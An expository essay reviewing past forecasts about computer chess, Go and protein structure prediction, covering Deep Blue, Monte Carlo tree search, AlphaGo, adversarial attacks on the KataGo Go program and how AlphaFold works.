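The forecasts from this period went wrong in both directions. The last two in the table come from a conference panel in Sydney that Levinson, Hsu and colleagues wrote up in *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991).

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Douglas Hofstadter, 1979: a program that can beat anyone will be generally intelligent | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 and could only play chess |
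| Garry Kasparov, 1988: no computer will beat a grandmaster before 2000 | Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later |
| Hsu and colleagues, 1990: a machine will beat the champion, perhaps by 1992 | Five years too early |
| Kasparov, about 1990: a billion positions a second will not be enough to beat me | He lost to a machine that examined 200 million |
| Jonathan Schaeffer, 1991: existing methods will not win a match against the champion "for a long time to come" | They won one six years later |
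| Marsland, 1991: the champion will lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25 | Kasparov lost a tournament game in 1996 and a six-game match in 1997 |

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made his forecast in the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and labelled it speculation. He imagined asking a champion program for a game and getting the reply "No, I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." His error was unusually informative because he had said what else such a program would be able to do. The computer scientist Ernest Davis returned to the passage after the first Deep Blue match, in 1996. Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue could not say whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, and could only produce "a next move of extraordinary quality".

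Davis still thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and steering towards those positions, which Deep Blue could not do. He had also relied on this ability in 1990, when he told Hsu and colleagues that a machine examining a billion positions a second might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!", because the very best players could prepare for a machine's special weaknesses. (Anatoly Karpov was the previous champion.) He had some evidence for this, since he had easily beaten Deep Thought in both games of a match in October 1989, and Levy had won his bets in much the same way. But the advantage lasts only as long as the weaknesses are big enough to exploit.

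Hsu and three fellow students built Deep Thought, which examined 750,000 positions a second and played at a rating of about 2600. IBM hired three of the four to design a successor at least a thousand times faster. A thousandfold increase in speed would let the machine search nearly four moves deeper. They expected each extra move to add 200 rating points, or almost 800 in total, so they forecast a rating of 3400, about 500 above Kasparov's best.

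Schaeffer, who wrote the leading checkers program, did not believe it. He said it was still easy to set up positions that a program would completely misjudge, even if it ran a thousand times faster. He was right, but a program can misjudge such positions and still be world champion.

### Deep Blue

Kasparov and Deep Blue played their first match in Philadelphia in February 1996. By then Deep Blue could examine about 100 million positions a second, but most experts still thought a champion's mind had the advantage, according to the New England News Collaborative (2026). Kasparov lost the first game, studied what had gone wrong, and won the match 4–2. By the rule of 200 points per move, Deep Blue should have been rated about 3150, or 250 points above Kasparov, and should have scored nearly five points out of six instead of two. Six games are a small sample, but the gap is large enough to suggest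 that extra depth was worth less against the champion than it had been in the 1970s.

IBM doubled Deep Blue's speed for the rematch in New York in May 1997. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes a 32-node computer with 512 chess chips that examined about 200 million positions a second. Its designers later gave the figures as 30 nodes and 480 chips. The main computer searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips, which searched the last few moves and scored the outcome. Deep Blue looked about twelve moves ahead in every line, six by each side, and much further in some. Like Deep Thought, it searched deeper wherever one side had only one good reply, because such lines often end in the loss of a piece or in checkmate. An early version of this rule had let the students' machine announce mate in 19 moves to a surprised master.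 Deep Blue therefore searched every move to a certain depth, as in type A, and then chose which lines to search further, as in type B.

Deep Blue also contained a great deal of chess knowledge. Its evaluation function, built into the chips, measured about 8,000 features of a position. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (*The New York Times*, 1997) describes how some of this knowledge got there. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin spent months playing positions against the machine and noting what it misjudged. For instance, Deep Blue would exchange pawns too early when this opened a file (a column of the board) for its rook. Benjamin saw that the rook was already well placed and that the exchange could wait, so the programmer Joe Hoane changed the evaluation function to award points for the rook before the file was open. Three more grandmasters helped with the openings.

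This was a change from the team's approach to Deep Thought. Hsu had argued at the 1991 panel that advice from chess experts sometimes made that machine worse, because they brought their prejudices along with their expertise. His team had instead adjusted many of its 120 or so evaluation settings automatically, by comparing its choices with the moves in 900 master games.

People remember the second game most. Deep Blue could have won material with a queen move, but it spent about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, and played a quiet bishop move that left Kasparov without counterplay. Kasparov said that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger", and he hinted that a person had intervened. Dreyfus had thought that the concept of danger would leave a chess program going in circles. Schaeffer and Plaat give an ordinary explanation, which is that the search had gone deep enough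 to find that the queen move would give Kasparov good play in return, and the evaluation function was good enough to weigh that against the material. Later in the same game, Deep Blue allowed Kasparov to force a draw by endless checks, because the line ran just beyond the depth of its search. Kasparov also missed the draw and resigned.

Before the match, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six. He won the first game, lost the second and drew the next three. In the sixth he played a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move, probably by getting two moves in the wrong order, and resigned after 19 moves. Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½. The result refuted the claim that a machine could not beat the champion in a match, but it is weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Later matches gave stronger evidence that computers could outplay the best humans.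 In 2006 Vladimir Kramnik, then champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz, which ran on an ordinary computer with two processors and examined only about 8 million positions a second.

Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, thought Deep Blue won because of its programming. He had compared its moves with those of Fritz, a commercial program running on a machine a thousand times less powerful. Fritz chose the same move within a minute or two 80% of the time, and never found perhaps 1% of Deep Blue's moves. Deep Blue's team agreed that better evaluation was the main improvement since 1996. But computation mattered too, since Fritz found most of the remaining moves when Friedel let it search for six or eight hours. Kasparov lost to a search program that depended on what grandmasters had taught its programmers, so "failed by search" is a fair verdict on the forecasts that he would win only if it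 doesn't mean search without knowledge.

### A position that engines misjudge

The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human understanding is not computation. In 2017 the Penrose Institute, which is named after him, published a chess problem meant to show what computers lack. White has only a king and a few pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but the pawns lock the queen and rooks into a corner, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by moving the king around on light squares, which a person sees after a little thought. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* reports that a chess program instead shows Black ahead by 25 to 31 pawns.

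But a program playing White holds the draw without a mistake. It only has to avoid losing moves, which its search can identify even if it doesn't evaluate the position as drawn. The problem is therefore evidence against the program understanding the position, in the sense of having a model that transfers to unusual cases, but hardly any evidence against its ability to play. In a game, a program playing Black might still give up a smaller but real advantage to enter a locked position like this one, because it wrongly evaluates that position as winning. Such positions are so rare that this barely affects engines' results, but they are exactly what Schaeffer had in mind in 1991.

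### Learned evaluation, and chess without search

The strongest engines no longer use formulas like Shannon's. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself, beat the leading engine, Stockfish, while examining about a thousandth as many positions. Stockfish's volunteer developers responded in 2020 by adding a small neural network based on Yu Nasu's design for shogi, or Japanese chess. They trained it on huge numbers of positions that engines had scored by searching. In 2023 they deleted the hand-written evaluation.

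The network has to be fast, because Stockfish still examines millions of positions a second. Its inputs record which piece stands on which square in relation to the king. Since a move usually changes only a few of these inputs, the program updates its previous calculation instead of starting again. Stockfish uses the network in an alpha-beta search that is far more selective than Deep Blue's. It searches moves that look poor less deeply, and returns to them only if they turn out better than expected. This is a safer form of Shannon's type B search, because the program can correct a wrong first judgment of a move.

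Richard Réti, a master of the 1920s, joked that he saw only one move ahead, but it was always the best one. Hsu and colleagues used the joke to make the point that a perfect evaluation would make search unnecessary. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind tested how close a network could come to that. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on each legal move in each position, which produced about 15 billion scores. Then they trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to predict the scores. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without considering the opponent's replies.

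The network reached a rating of 2895 against people at fast chess on Lichess, which is grandmaster strength, although ratings there run higher than in tournaments. Against other programs its rating was only about 2300. It also sometimes failed to finish off won games, because it rated several winning moves as equally good and switched between them without making progress. Still, its play is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can play chess at a high level without calculating ahead. The network did rely on calculation done beforehand, since it learned from scores that Stockfish had produced by searching for a twentieth of a second each. A single copy of Stockfish would need about 24 years to produce them all.

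## Did Go need more than search?

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, Go became the next benchmark for game programs. Programmers tried the chess design of minimax search with a hand-written evaluation function, but *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that it did not work well enough.

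One reason was that an average Go position has 200 to 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. George Johnson's article *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (*The New York Times*, 1997) gives figures for a machine as fast as Deep Blue that looks 14 moves ahead, seven by each side. Such a machine would need about five minutes to choose a move in chess and, even with good pruning, a year and a half in Go.

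The other reason was that nobody had a simple formula for judging who is ahead. A chess program can get a fair estimate by counting pieces, but all Go stones are alike, and a stone only counts if the opponent can't capture it. A group that surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe, because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it and the rules forbid playing in either one while the other is open. Most groups in the middle of a game are much less clear, and one more stone may save or kill them. A program might have to search thousands of positions to score a single one.

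Programmers therefore built human knowledge into their programs. David Fotland's The Many Faces of Go, one of the strongest programs of the 1990s, recognised about 1,100 patterns and used about 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking a weak group. These let it consider only five or ten moves per turn, much like Shannon's type B program. A bright beginner could still overtake it within months.

### A hundred years or ten

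That comparison with a beginner came from Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go," he told Johnson, adding that it might take even longer. Fotland said, "Brute-force searching is completely and utterly worthless for Go." He thought a program would have to play "smart like a person". Johnson wrote that a computer victory over a Go champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming as good as the real thing. His view resembles Hofstadter's forecast about chess.

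Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers, wrote in *Cracking Go* (*IEEE Spectrum*, 2007) that "a world-champion-level Go machine can be built within 10 years" using the method that had worked in chess, "brute force, basically". Part of his argument was that the leading Go programmers belittled brute force just as chess experts had forty years earlier.

Hsu's plan started with null-move pruning, which lets a program abandon a line if one side would still be well ahead after giving up a turn. He estimated that, together with alpha-beta, it reduces the effective branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves, which is less than 4 for Go. A machine with Deep Blue's speed could then look 12 moves ahead. To score the final positions, it would work out each local fight once and reuse the answer until something nearby changed. Scoring each position might still require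 searching up to a million more, so Hsu wanted a machine a million times as fast as Deep Blue. He expected a factor of 100 from newer chips, another 100 from running 480 of them together, and another 100 from ten years of progress in hardware.

### Search by random games

In 2006 the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom described a different kind of search, called Monte Carlo tree search, which he used in his program Crazy Stone. To judge a position without an evaluation formula, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. One random game is weak evidence about the position, but if Black wins 700 out of 1,000, Black is probably ahead.

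The program does not spread these random games, or play-outs, evenly over all the legal moves. It builds a tree by repeating four steps:

1. *Select.* From the current position, it follows moves it has already tried, choosing the one with the highest score each time.
2. *Expand.* When it reaches a position with an untried move, it adds that move to the tree.
3. *Play out.* It plays random moves from there to the end of the game.
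4. *Update.* It adds the result to the record of every move it followed in the tree.

A common formula for the score in the first step is

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the program has tried the move, w is how many of those tries won for the player making it, N is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The first part is the move's win rate. The second part is a bonus for moves that the program has rarely tried. With three moves, 20 tries so far and c = 1, the scores might look like this:

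| Move | Wins and tries | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| B | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.11 |
| C | 0 of 2 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The program tries C next, although C has lost both times, because two random games are too few to rule it out. If C loses again, its score drops to 1.01 and the program returns to A. After thousands of repetitions, most of the tries have gone to the best moves, and the program plays the one it has tried most. The tree is deep where the moves look good and shallow elsewhere, so having 200 legal moves is much less of a problem.

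Monte Carlo tree search needed little knowledge of Go, yet it soon did better than programs like Fotland's. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional, Norimoto Yoda, with a head start of four stones. That May, Coulom told *Wired* magazine that it would take maybe ten years for a program to beat the best players without a head start, though he did not like making predictions. Two months later *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) suggested that randomness might finally let programs master the game. Jonathan Schaeffer had been too pessimistic about chess in 1991.

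### What the networks added

In October 2015 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, who had won 18 international titles, four games to one, losing only the fourth game.

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks. The policy network proposed moves. DeepMind first trained it to predict human experts' moves and then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network judged positions, and DeepMind trained it to predict who would win the policy network's games. During a search, the policy network directed most of the tries to a few likely moves. AlphaGo scored each new position by combining the value network's estimate with the result of a fast play-out. In the first AlphaGo paper, Silver et al. (2016) reported that the policy network without any search played about as well as the best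 Monte Carlo programs, which simulated thousands of games for each decision.

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes a single network that both proposes moves and evaluates positions. The network started from random play. For each move in its training games, the program ran a search of 1,600 tries, which usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then adjusted the network to predict the search's move choices and the winner of the game, and the improved network made the next searches better. The search used the network's evaluations instead of random play-outs.

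The selection formula changed too. The bonus is now proportional to P/(1 + n), where P is the probability that the network gives the move. Suppose it gives 60% to A, 35% to B and 5% to C in the example above. C's bonus was more than twice as large as A's under the old formula, but now A's is more than three times as large as C's. The program may never return to C. That saves a lot of computation if the network is right about C, but the program could miss a good move if the network is wrong.

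After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days and compared it with earlier versions on the kind of rating scale used in chess, with five seconds allowed for each move.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which won 60 online games against top professionals | 4,858 |
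| The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol | 3,739 |
| The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network, without search | 3,055 |

When AlphaGo Zero's network simply played the move it rated highest, without looking ahead, it was only 89 rating points weaker than the earlier program that had beaten the European champion while running on 176 graphics processors. Search added another 2,130 points. *Truth From Zero* (2017) puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players, so the network alone was several hundred points below them and needed search to surpass them.

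These ratings don't neatly separate the effect of search from that of the network, though. The network had learned from searches of 1,600 tries per move, so search also contributed to its rating of 3,055. The network's design mattered too. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points, and that combining the two networks into one added about 600 more.

### How the forecasts did

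| Forecast | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years or more | Wrong, it took less than 19 | None given |
| Fotland, 1997: brute force is worthless, and a program must play like a person | None given | Right about brute force, doubtful about the rest |
| Hsu, 2007: within ten years, by brute force | Right, it took eight and a half | Wrong |
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years | Too late, it took less than two | None given |
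| Schaeffer and colleagues, 2014: randomness may do it | None given | Partly right, since AlphaGo used random play-outs but AlphaGo Zero did not |

One can read this record as a defeat for the sceptics. Most people in 1997 would have judged the predictions only by when a computer beat a champion, and Hut's date was off by about eighty years. Go players supposedly had an intuition that machines lacked, but a network could learn it from examples. Johnson's larger inference also failed, because AlphaGo could only play Go.

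Another reading is that the sceptics were right about what Go required. No program has beaten a top Go player with the kind of search that won at chess. AlphaGo succeeded because it could recognise good moves and strong positions, abilities that Go experts had said programs lacked. During training, AlphaGo Zero searched about 4,000 positions a second, whereas Deep Blue had examined 200 million a second at chess, and Hsu's gut feeling was that Go would take a trillion.

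Under the verdicts set out earlier, Hut's claim about performance failed by another method, and Fotland's claim about method still stands. It stands partly because nobody built Hsu's machine, and nobody had much reason to once neural networks worked. Fotland was also less right than he appears about playing like a person. Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did but played worse.

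### Beating a superhuman program

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu and many volunteers have trained in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. For *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. During its search, it could also run KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

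The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds and captures. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and often the estimate collapses only one move before the capture. The attacker loses to most amateurs. Yet it won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to outplay any professional. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

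People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90% of the time. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone.

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting some of KataGo's training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested this defence and two others. The second defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the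 board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
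| Nine rounds of attack and defence, new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they do not show a steady trend. Search did help. *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary, reports that the attacker that won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions. The new attacker in the sixth row won 81% at 512 positions. But none of the defences stopped every attack, and most of the successful attacks still used rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo would give away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions would then prevent it from recapturing. That attack won 91% of games at 512 positions per move.

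These are the latest published win rates for the attacks. According to KataGo's training site, the project later switched to stronger transformer networks in August 2026. The vision transformer's result suggests that a new type of network will not remove the weakness by itself. However, the vision transformer was a much weaker player, and the attacks in the table were not aimed at the new networks.

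Wu gave a plausible explanation in a discussion of *Beyond the Board*. Fights between groups vary enormously. KataGo learns the ordinary ones well because they come up often enough in its games against itself, but rings are rare, and what it learns from ordinary fights does not carry over to them. A person who can count the empty points around an ordinary group can also count them around a ring. If understanding means having a compact model that transfers to new cases, KataGo has a poor understanding of when a group is safe, which is one of the most basic ideas in Go.

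Other programs of this kind have had trouble with basics too. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, though beginners learn this simple chase across the board in their first lessons. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled ladders. In smaller games, researchers can use an exact solver to measure how often such programs make mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) describes a program trained on Connect Four and examines 814 positions in which the player to move should have lost against perfect play. That player still won 117 of them because the program, which played both sides, made mistakes when playing for the opponent.

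The locked chess position from the Penrose Institute showed a gap in chess programs' understanding that hardly affects their results. KataGo's weakness, by contrast, can make it lose to anyone who knows about it. That still doesn't vindicate Hut's forecast, because the attacker wins by exploiting one flaw, not by playing Go well.

A match in July 2026 better shows how people compare with KataGo in normal play. Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, won two games to one after starting each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 or 18 points. Reports of the match do not describe any ring attack. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns, according to the *Yangcheng Evening News* (羊城晚报, 2026). The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (信報財經新聞, 2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by four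 and a half points after avoiding fights where he could, and won the third by eleven and a half. KataGo reduced his lead even in the games it lost, so it would probably have won all three on equal terms.

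## What solved protein structure prediction?

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. In water the chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids quickly, but measuring the shape, for example with X-rays, can take months or years. Structure prediction means working out the shape from the sequence alone. By the 1960s researchers had good reason to think that the sequence contains enough information for this, because an unfolded protein often folds back into its original shape when returned to mild, salty water. Prediction is difficult because of a combinatorial explosion like the one in chess and Go. A chain has far too many possible shapes to check one by one, yet the molecule itself folds in seconds.

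### Levinthal's argument

Suppose a protein is a chain of 100 links, each of which can take three positions. The chain then has 3¹⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷, possible shapes. A protein that tried 10¹³ of them every second would need about 10²⁷ years to try them all, yet real proteins fold in seconds or less. Biologists call this Levinthal's paradox, after the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, but the numbers here come from *Levinthal's paradox* (Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi, 1992).

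Levinthal's own figure was far larger, at 10³⁰⁰ configurations. In *How to Fold Graciously* (1969), the notes of a talk, he considered a protein of 150 amino acids with 450 adjustable angles, each measured only to about a tenth of a radian, or six degrees. He estimated that a protein could go through at most about 10⁸ configurations before it finished folding.

He concluded that proteins do not search at random, and thought that short stretches of the chain quickly form stable local structures that guide how the rest folds. He also doubted that the final shape must be the one with the lowest energy, since a protein might settle into the first sufficiently stable shape it reached. One enzyme he studied refolded fastest at 37°C and much more slowly at higher temperatures, but once folded it was stable up to 90°C. Whether it reached its shape therefore depended on the folding route as well as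 the shape's stability.

None of this implied that a computer could not predict structures. Levinthal had come to the question while trying to predict them with one. *Are There Pathways for Protein Folding?* (Levinthal, 1968) describes a program that displayed a molecule on a screen and let the investigator push and pull its parts while the computer refined the details. Levinthal did not intend the program to search every configuration for the lowest energy.

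Zwanzig and colleagues showed how little guidance a folding chain needs. In their model each link is either right or wrong, there are two ways of being wrong, and a wrong link costs some extra energy, U. The average time to get all N links right at once is roughly

(1 + K)ᴺ / (N k₀), where K = 2e^(−U/kT)

Here k₀ is the rate at which a right link goes wrong, and kT is the typical energy of random jostling at temperature T. For 100 links, with each wrong link correcting itself a billion times a second, the formula gives these times:

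| Energy cost of a wrong link | How often each link is right | Average time to fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | About 10²⁹ years |
| 1 kT | 58% | About 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 79% | About 1 second |
| 3 kT | 91% | About a millionth of a second |

An energy penalty of 2 kT is small by chemical standards, so the paradox disappears once a slight energy difference favors some shapes over others while the chain is still folding. But the model assumes that each link can find its correct position independently of the others. In a real protein, amino acids far apart in the chain end up side by side, and whether one is well placed depends on where the others are.

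### Proofs that folding is hard

Those long-range interactions also make the problem hard in the mathematical sense, as Karplus (1997) points out in *The Levinthal paradox*. Ron Unger and John Moult proved in 1993 that finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in a simplified model of proteins. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for every case of it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found one. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that the problem is NP-hard even in a simpler model, in which each amino acid occupies a point on a cubic grid and either avoids water or does not. The lowest-energy shape in that model is the one that puts the most pairs of water-avoiding amino acids next to each other.

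This result applies only to methods that must work in every case. Mathematicians prove such results by constructing special chains that encode some other hard puzzle. A method could fail on those chains and still work on every protein in nature. Natural proteins are also an unusual sample of possible chains, because a chain that could not fold in a reasonable time would be no use to the organism. Levinthal thought that a random sequence of 150 amino acids would probably not fold into a unique shape.

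Even some random chains fold easily in simulation. Karplus describes a simulation of 200 random chains, each with 27 beads on a grid. At least 30 of them reached their lowest-energy shape in about 50 million steps, although each had about 10¹⁶ possible shapes. Longer chains may well be harder to fold, but the result shows that the number of possible shapes is a poor guide to how long a search will take.

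A structure predictor also doesn't have to search for the lowest energy. It can use any information that correlates with the right shape, such as the measured shapes of similar proteins. In 1997, 23 years before this method succeeded, Karplus correctly expected success to depend "mainly on the analysis of known structures" and not on simulating the folding chain.

Moult evidently did not see his own proof as a reason to give up. He helped found the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet made public, so research groups cannot tune their methods to the answers. The groups submit predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the measured structures.

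Protein folding therefore differs from chess and Go in that none of the scientists discussed here, from Levinthal to Karplus, predicted that computation could never find protein structures. AlphaFold thus refuted no prominent performance claim, and protein folding counts as another defeat for believers in human insight only if someone can identify a prediction that failed. Levinthal's argument supports a method claim, that random search through all the shapes will not work, and that claim still stands.

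Some people hold that success was foreseeable. According to *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that, since evolution keeps finding sequences that fold reliably, the problem must have a benign structure that machine learning could recover. The argument for a benign structure is a good reply to anyone who relies on the NP-hardness proofs, but it isn't a reason to favor machine learning in particular, because such a structure should also help a simulation or a search.

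### Simulating the physics

The most direct approach is to calculate the forces on every atom, move the atoms slightly and repeat. Hayes (1998), in the American Scientist article *Prototeins*, called prediction by this method a distant goal because hours of computing produced only a few picoseconds (trillionths of a second) of motion. At one picosecond an hour, simulating a millisecond of folding would take about 114,000 years.

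D. E. Shaw Research, a private laboratory in New York, built a special-purpose computer called Anton to close that gap. In 2011 Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues there reported simulations of 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids each. The simulations covered between 100 microseconds and about a millisecond of motion, and a millisecond takes several hundred billion steps. With a single set of equations for the forces, the simulated proteins folded into their known structures, then repeatedly unfolded and refolded. The method succeeded without learning from known structures, although researchers had fitted some of the numbers in the equations to experiments. But the laboratory had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast, and many proteins are several times longer and take seconds or more to fold.

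### Searching with fragments

Rosetta, a program that David Baker's group at the University of Washington released in the late 1990s, searches for a low-energy structure instead of simulating the protein's motion. It assembles a whole chain from short fragments of known structures whose sequences resemble parts of the target. It then changes the chain at random, by swapping in another fragment or turning a link, and calculates the new energy. It keeps the change if the energy falls and usually rejects it if the energy rises. This is heuristic search with energy as the evaluation function. The fragments narrow the search to plausible structures, much as early chess programs narrowed theirs to a list of plausible moves.

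The Baker Lab's *The first close to atomic-level resolution, blind ab initio structure prediction* reports a prediction made with this approach at CASP in 2004, which was on average 1.5 ångströms from the measured structure. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart.) Such results were rare because the true structure was hard to find. Even a small protein has around 1,000 adjustable quantities, and shapes very close to the right one can have high energies because two atoms overlap. Rosetta would usually have identified the true structure if it had found it, since its energy formula nearly always gave that structure a lower energy than any wrong one.

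### Players against the program

Baker's group ran many of these searches on the home computers of volunteers, whose screens showed the protein folding. In the interview *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that some volunteers wrote to say that the computer was not doing very well and that they could do better. His group and a team of computer scientists turned the folding into a game, Foldit, which made it possible to test that claim.

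*Predicting protein structures with a multiplayer online game* (Cooper, Khatib and colleagues, 2010) describes how the game works. Players start with a badly folded protein and try to lower its Rosetta energy, which the game shows as a score. They can pull on the chain, hold parts together with virtual rubber bands, freeze other parts, and run Rosetta's routines to tidy up the result. Few of the best players worked in biochemistry.

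The researchers set ten puzzles on proteins for which neither the structure nor that of a related protein was public. They compared the best-scoring player's structure with the best result of an automatic Rosetta procedure that started from the same models.

| Number of puzzles | Players' distance from the true structure | Rosetta's distance |
|---|---|---|
| 2, players much better | 1.4 and 1.8 Å | 4.5 and 3.7 Å |
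| 3, players somewhat better | 3.5 to 5.7 Å | 4.3 to 6.6 Å |
| 3, about level | 2.6 to 3.5 Å | 2.3 to 3.5 Å |
| 2, Rosetta closer but both wrong | 6.9 and 10.6 Å | 5.8 and 5.7 Å |

In the puzzle with the clearest result, two neighbouring strands were in each other's places. To swap them back, a player had to pull the structure apart, which made its energy much higher for a while. The winning player kept going and ended up 1.4 ångströms from the correct structure. Rosetta had also found some half-swapped structures, but it discarded them because their energies were high. National Geographic's *Foldit* quotes a player who said that computers "lack the intuitive sense of knowing when to crunch numbers".

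Cooper and colleagues similarly concluded that people are good at seeing what is wrong with a structure and at inventing new ways to search. The evidence supports this for structures that are already partly correct, but players often had trouble when they started from a fully stretched-out chain. Only 8% of players made the strand swap, and the comparison used the best score among all players, so the success came partly from many attempts and an automatic way to choose between them. The players also had Rosetta's tools, so the comparison was between Rosetta alone and people using most of the same program.

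Results from ten puzzles can show that one automatic procedure was missing something in 2010, but not that only a person could supply it. Cooper and colleagues did not claim the latter. They hoped that studying the players' strategies would lead to better algorithms, but the program that overtook Rosetta did not imitate the players. Foldit players still do useful work, and *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* (2025) reports that they have improved structures that laboratories had already measured.

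### What AlphaFold did instead

DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, entered CASP with its first AlphaFold in 2018 and with a largely new system, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. To calculate CASP's main score, assessors lay the prediction over the measured structure, find the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct places, and average the four percentages. A prediction that scores above 90 out of 100 is roughly as accurate as a structure measured by experiment.

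AlphaFold 2's median score in 2020 was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest group of targets. John Jumper and colleagues at DeepMind reported a median error of 0.96 ångströms along the chain's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next-best group. Jumper and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, who received half of it for designing new proteins.

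AlphaFold 2 gets much of its information from evolution. Suppose position 12 in a chain has a positive charge, position 80 has a negative one, and the two attract each other in the folded protein. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the protein may stop working unless position 80 becomes positive. Related proteins in thousands of other species will therefore tend to have opposite charges at these positions, though which one is positive varies. When two positions change together like this, they are probably close together in the folded shape.

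The prediction takes four steps:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up, so that matching positions are in the same column. It may also retrieve a few known structures of similar proteins.
2. A neural network builds a table with an entry for every pair of positions. It updates the table and the lined-up sequences from each other 48 times. Part of the network compares positions in threes, because if A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C.
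3. Another part of the network turns the table into coordinates for the atoms and estimates how accurate each region is.
4. The program feeds the result back into the network and repeats the process a few times.

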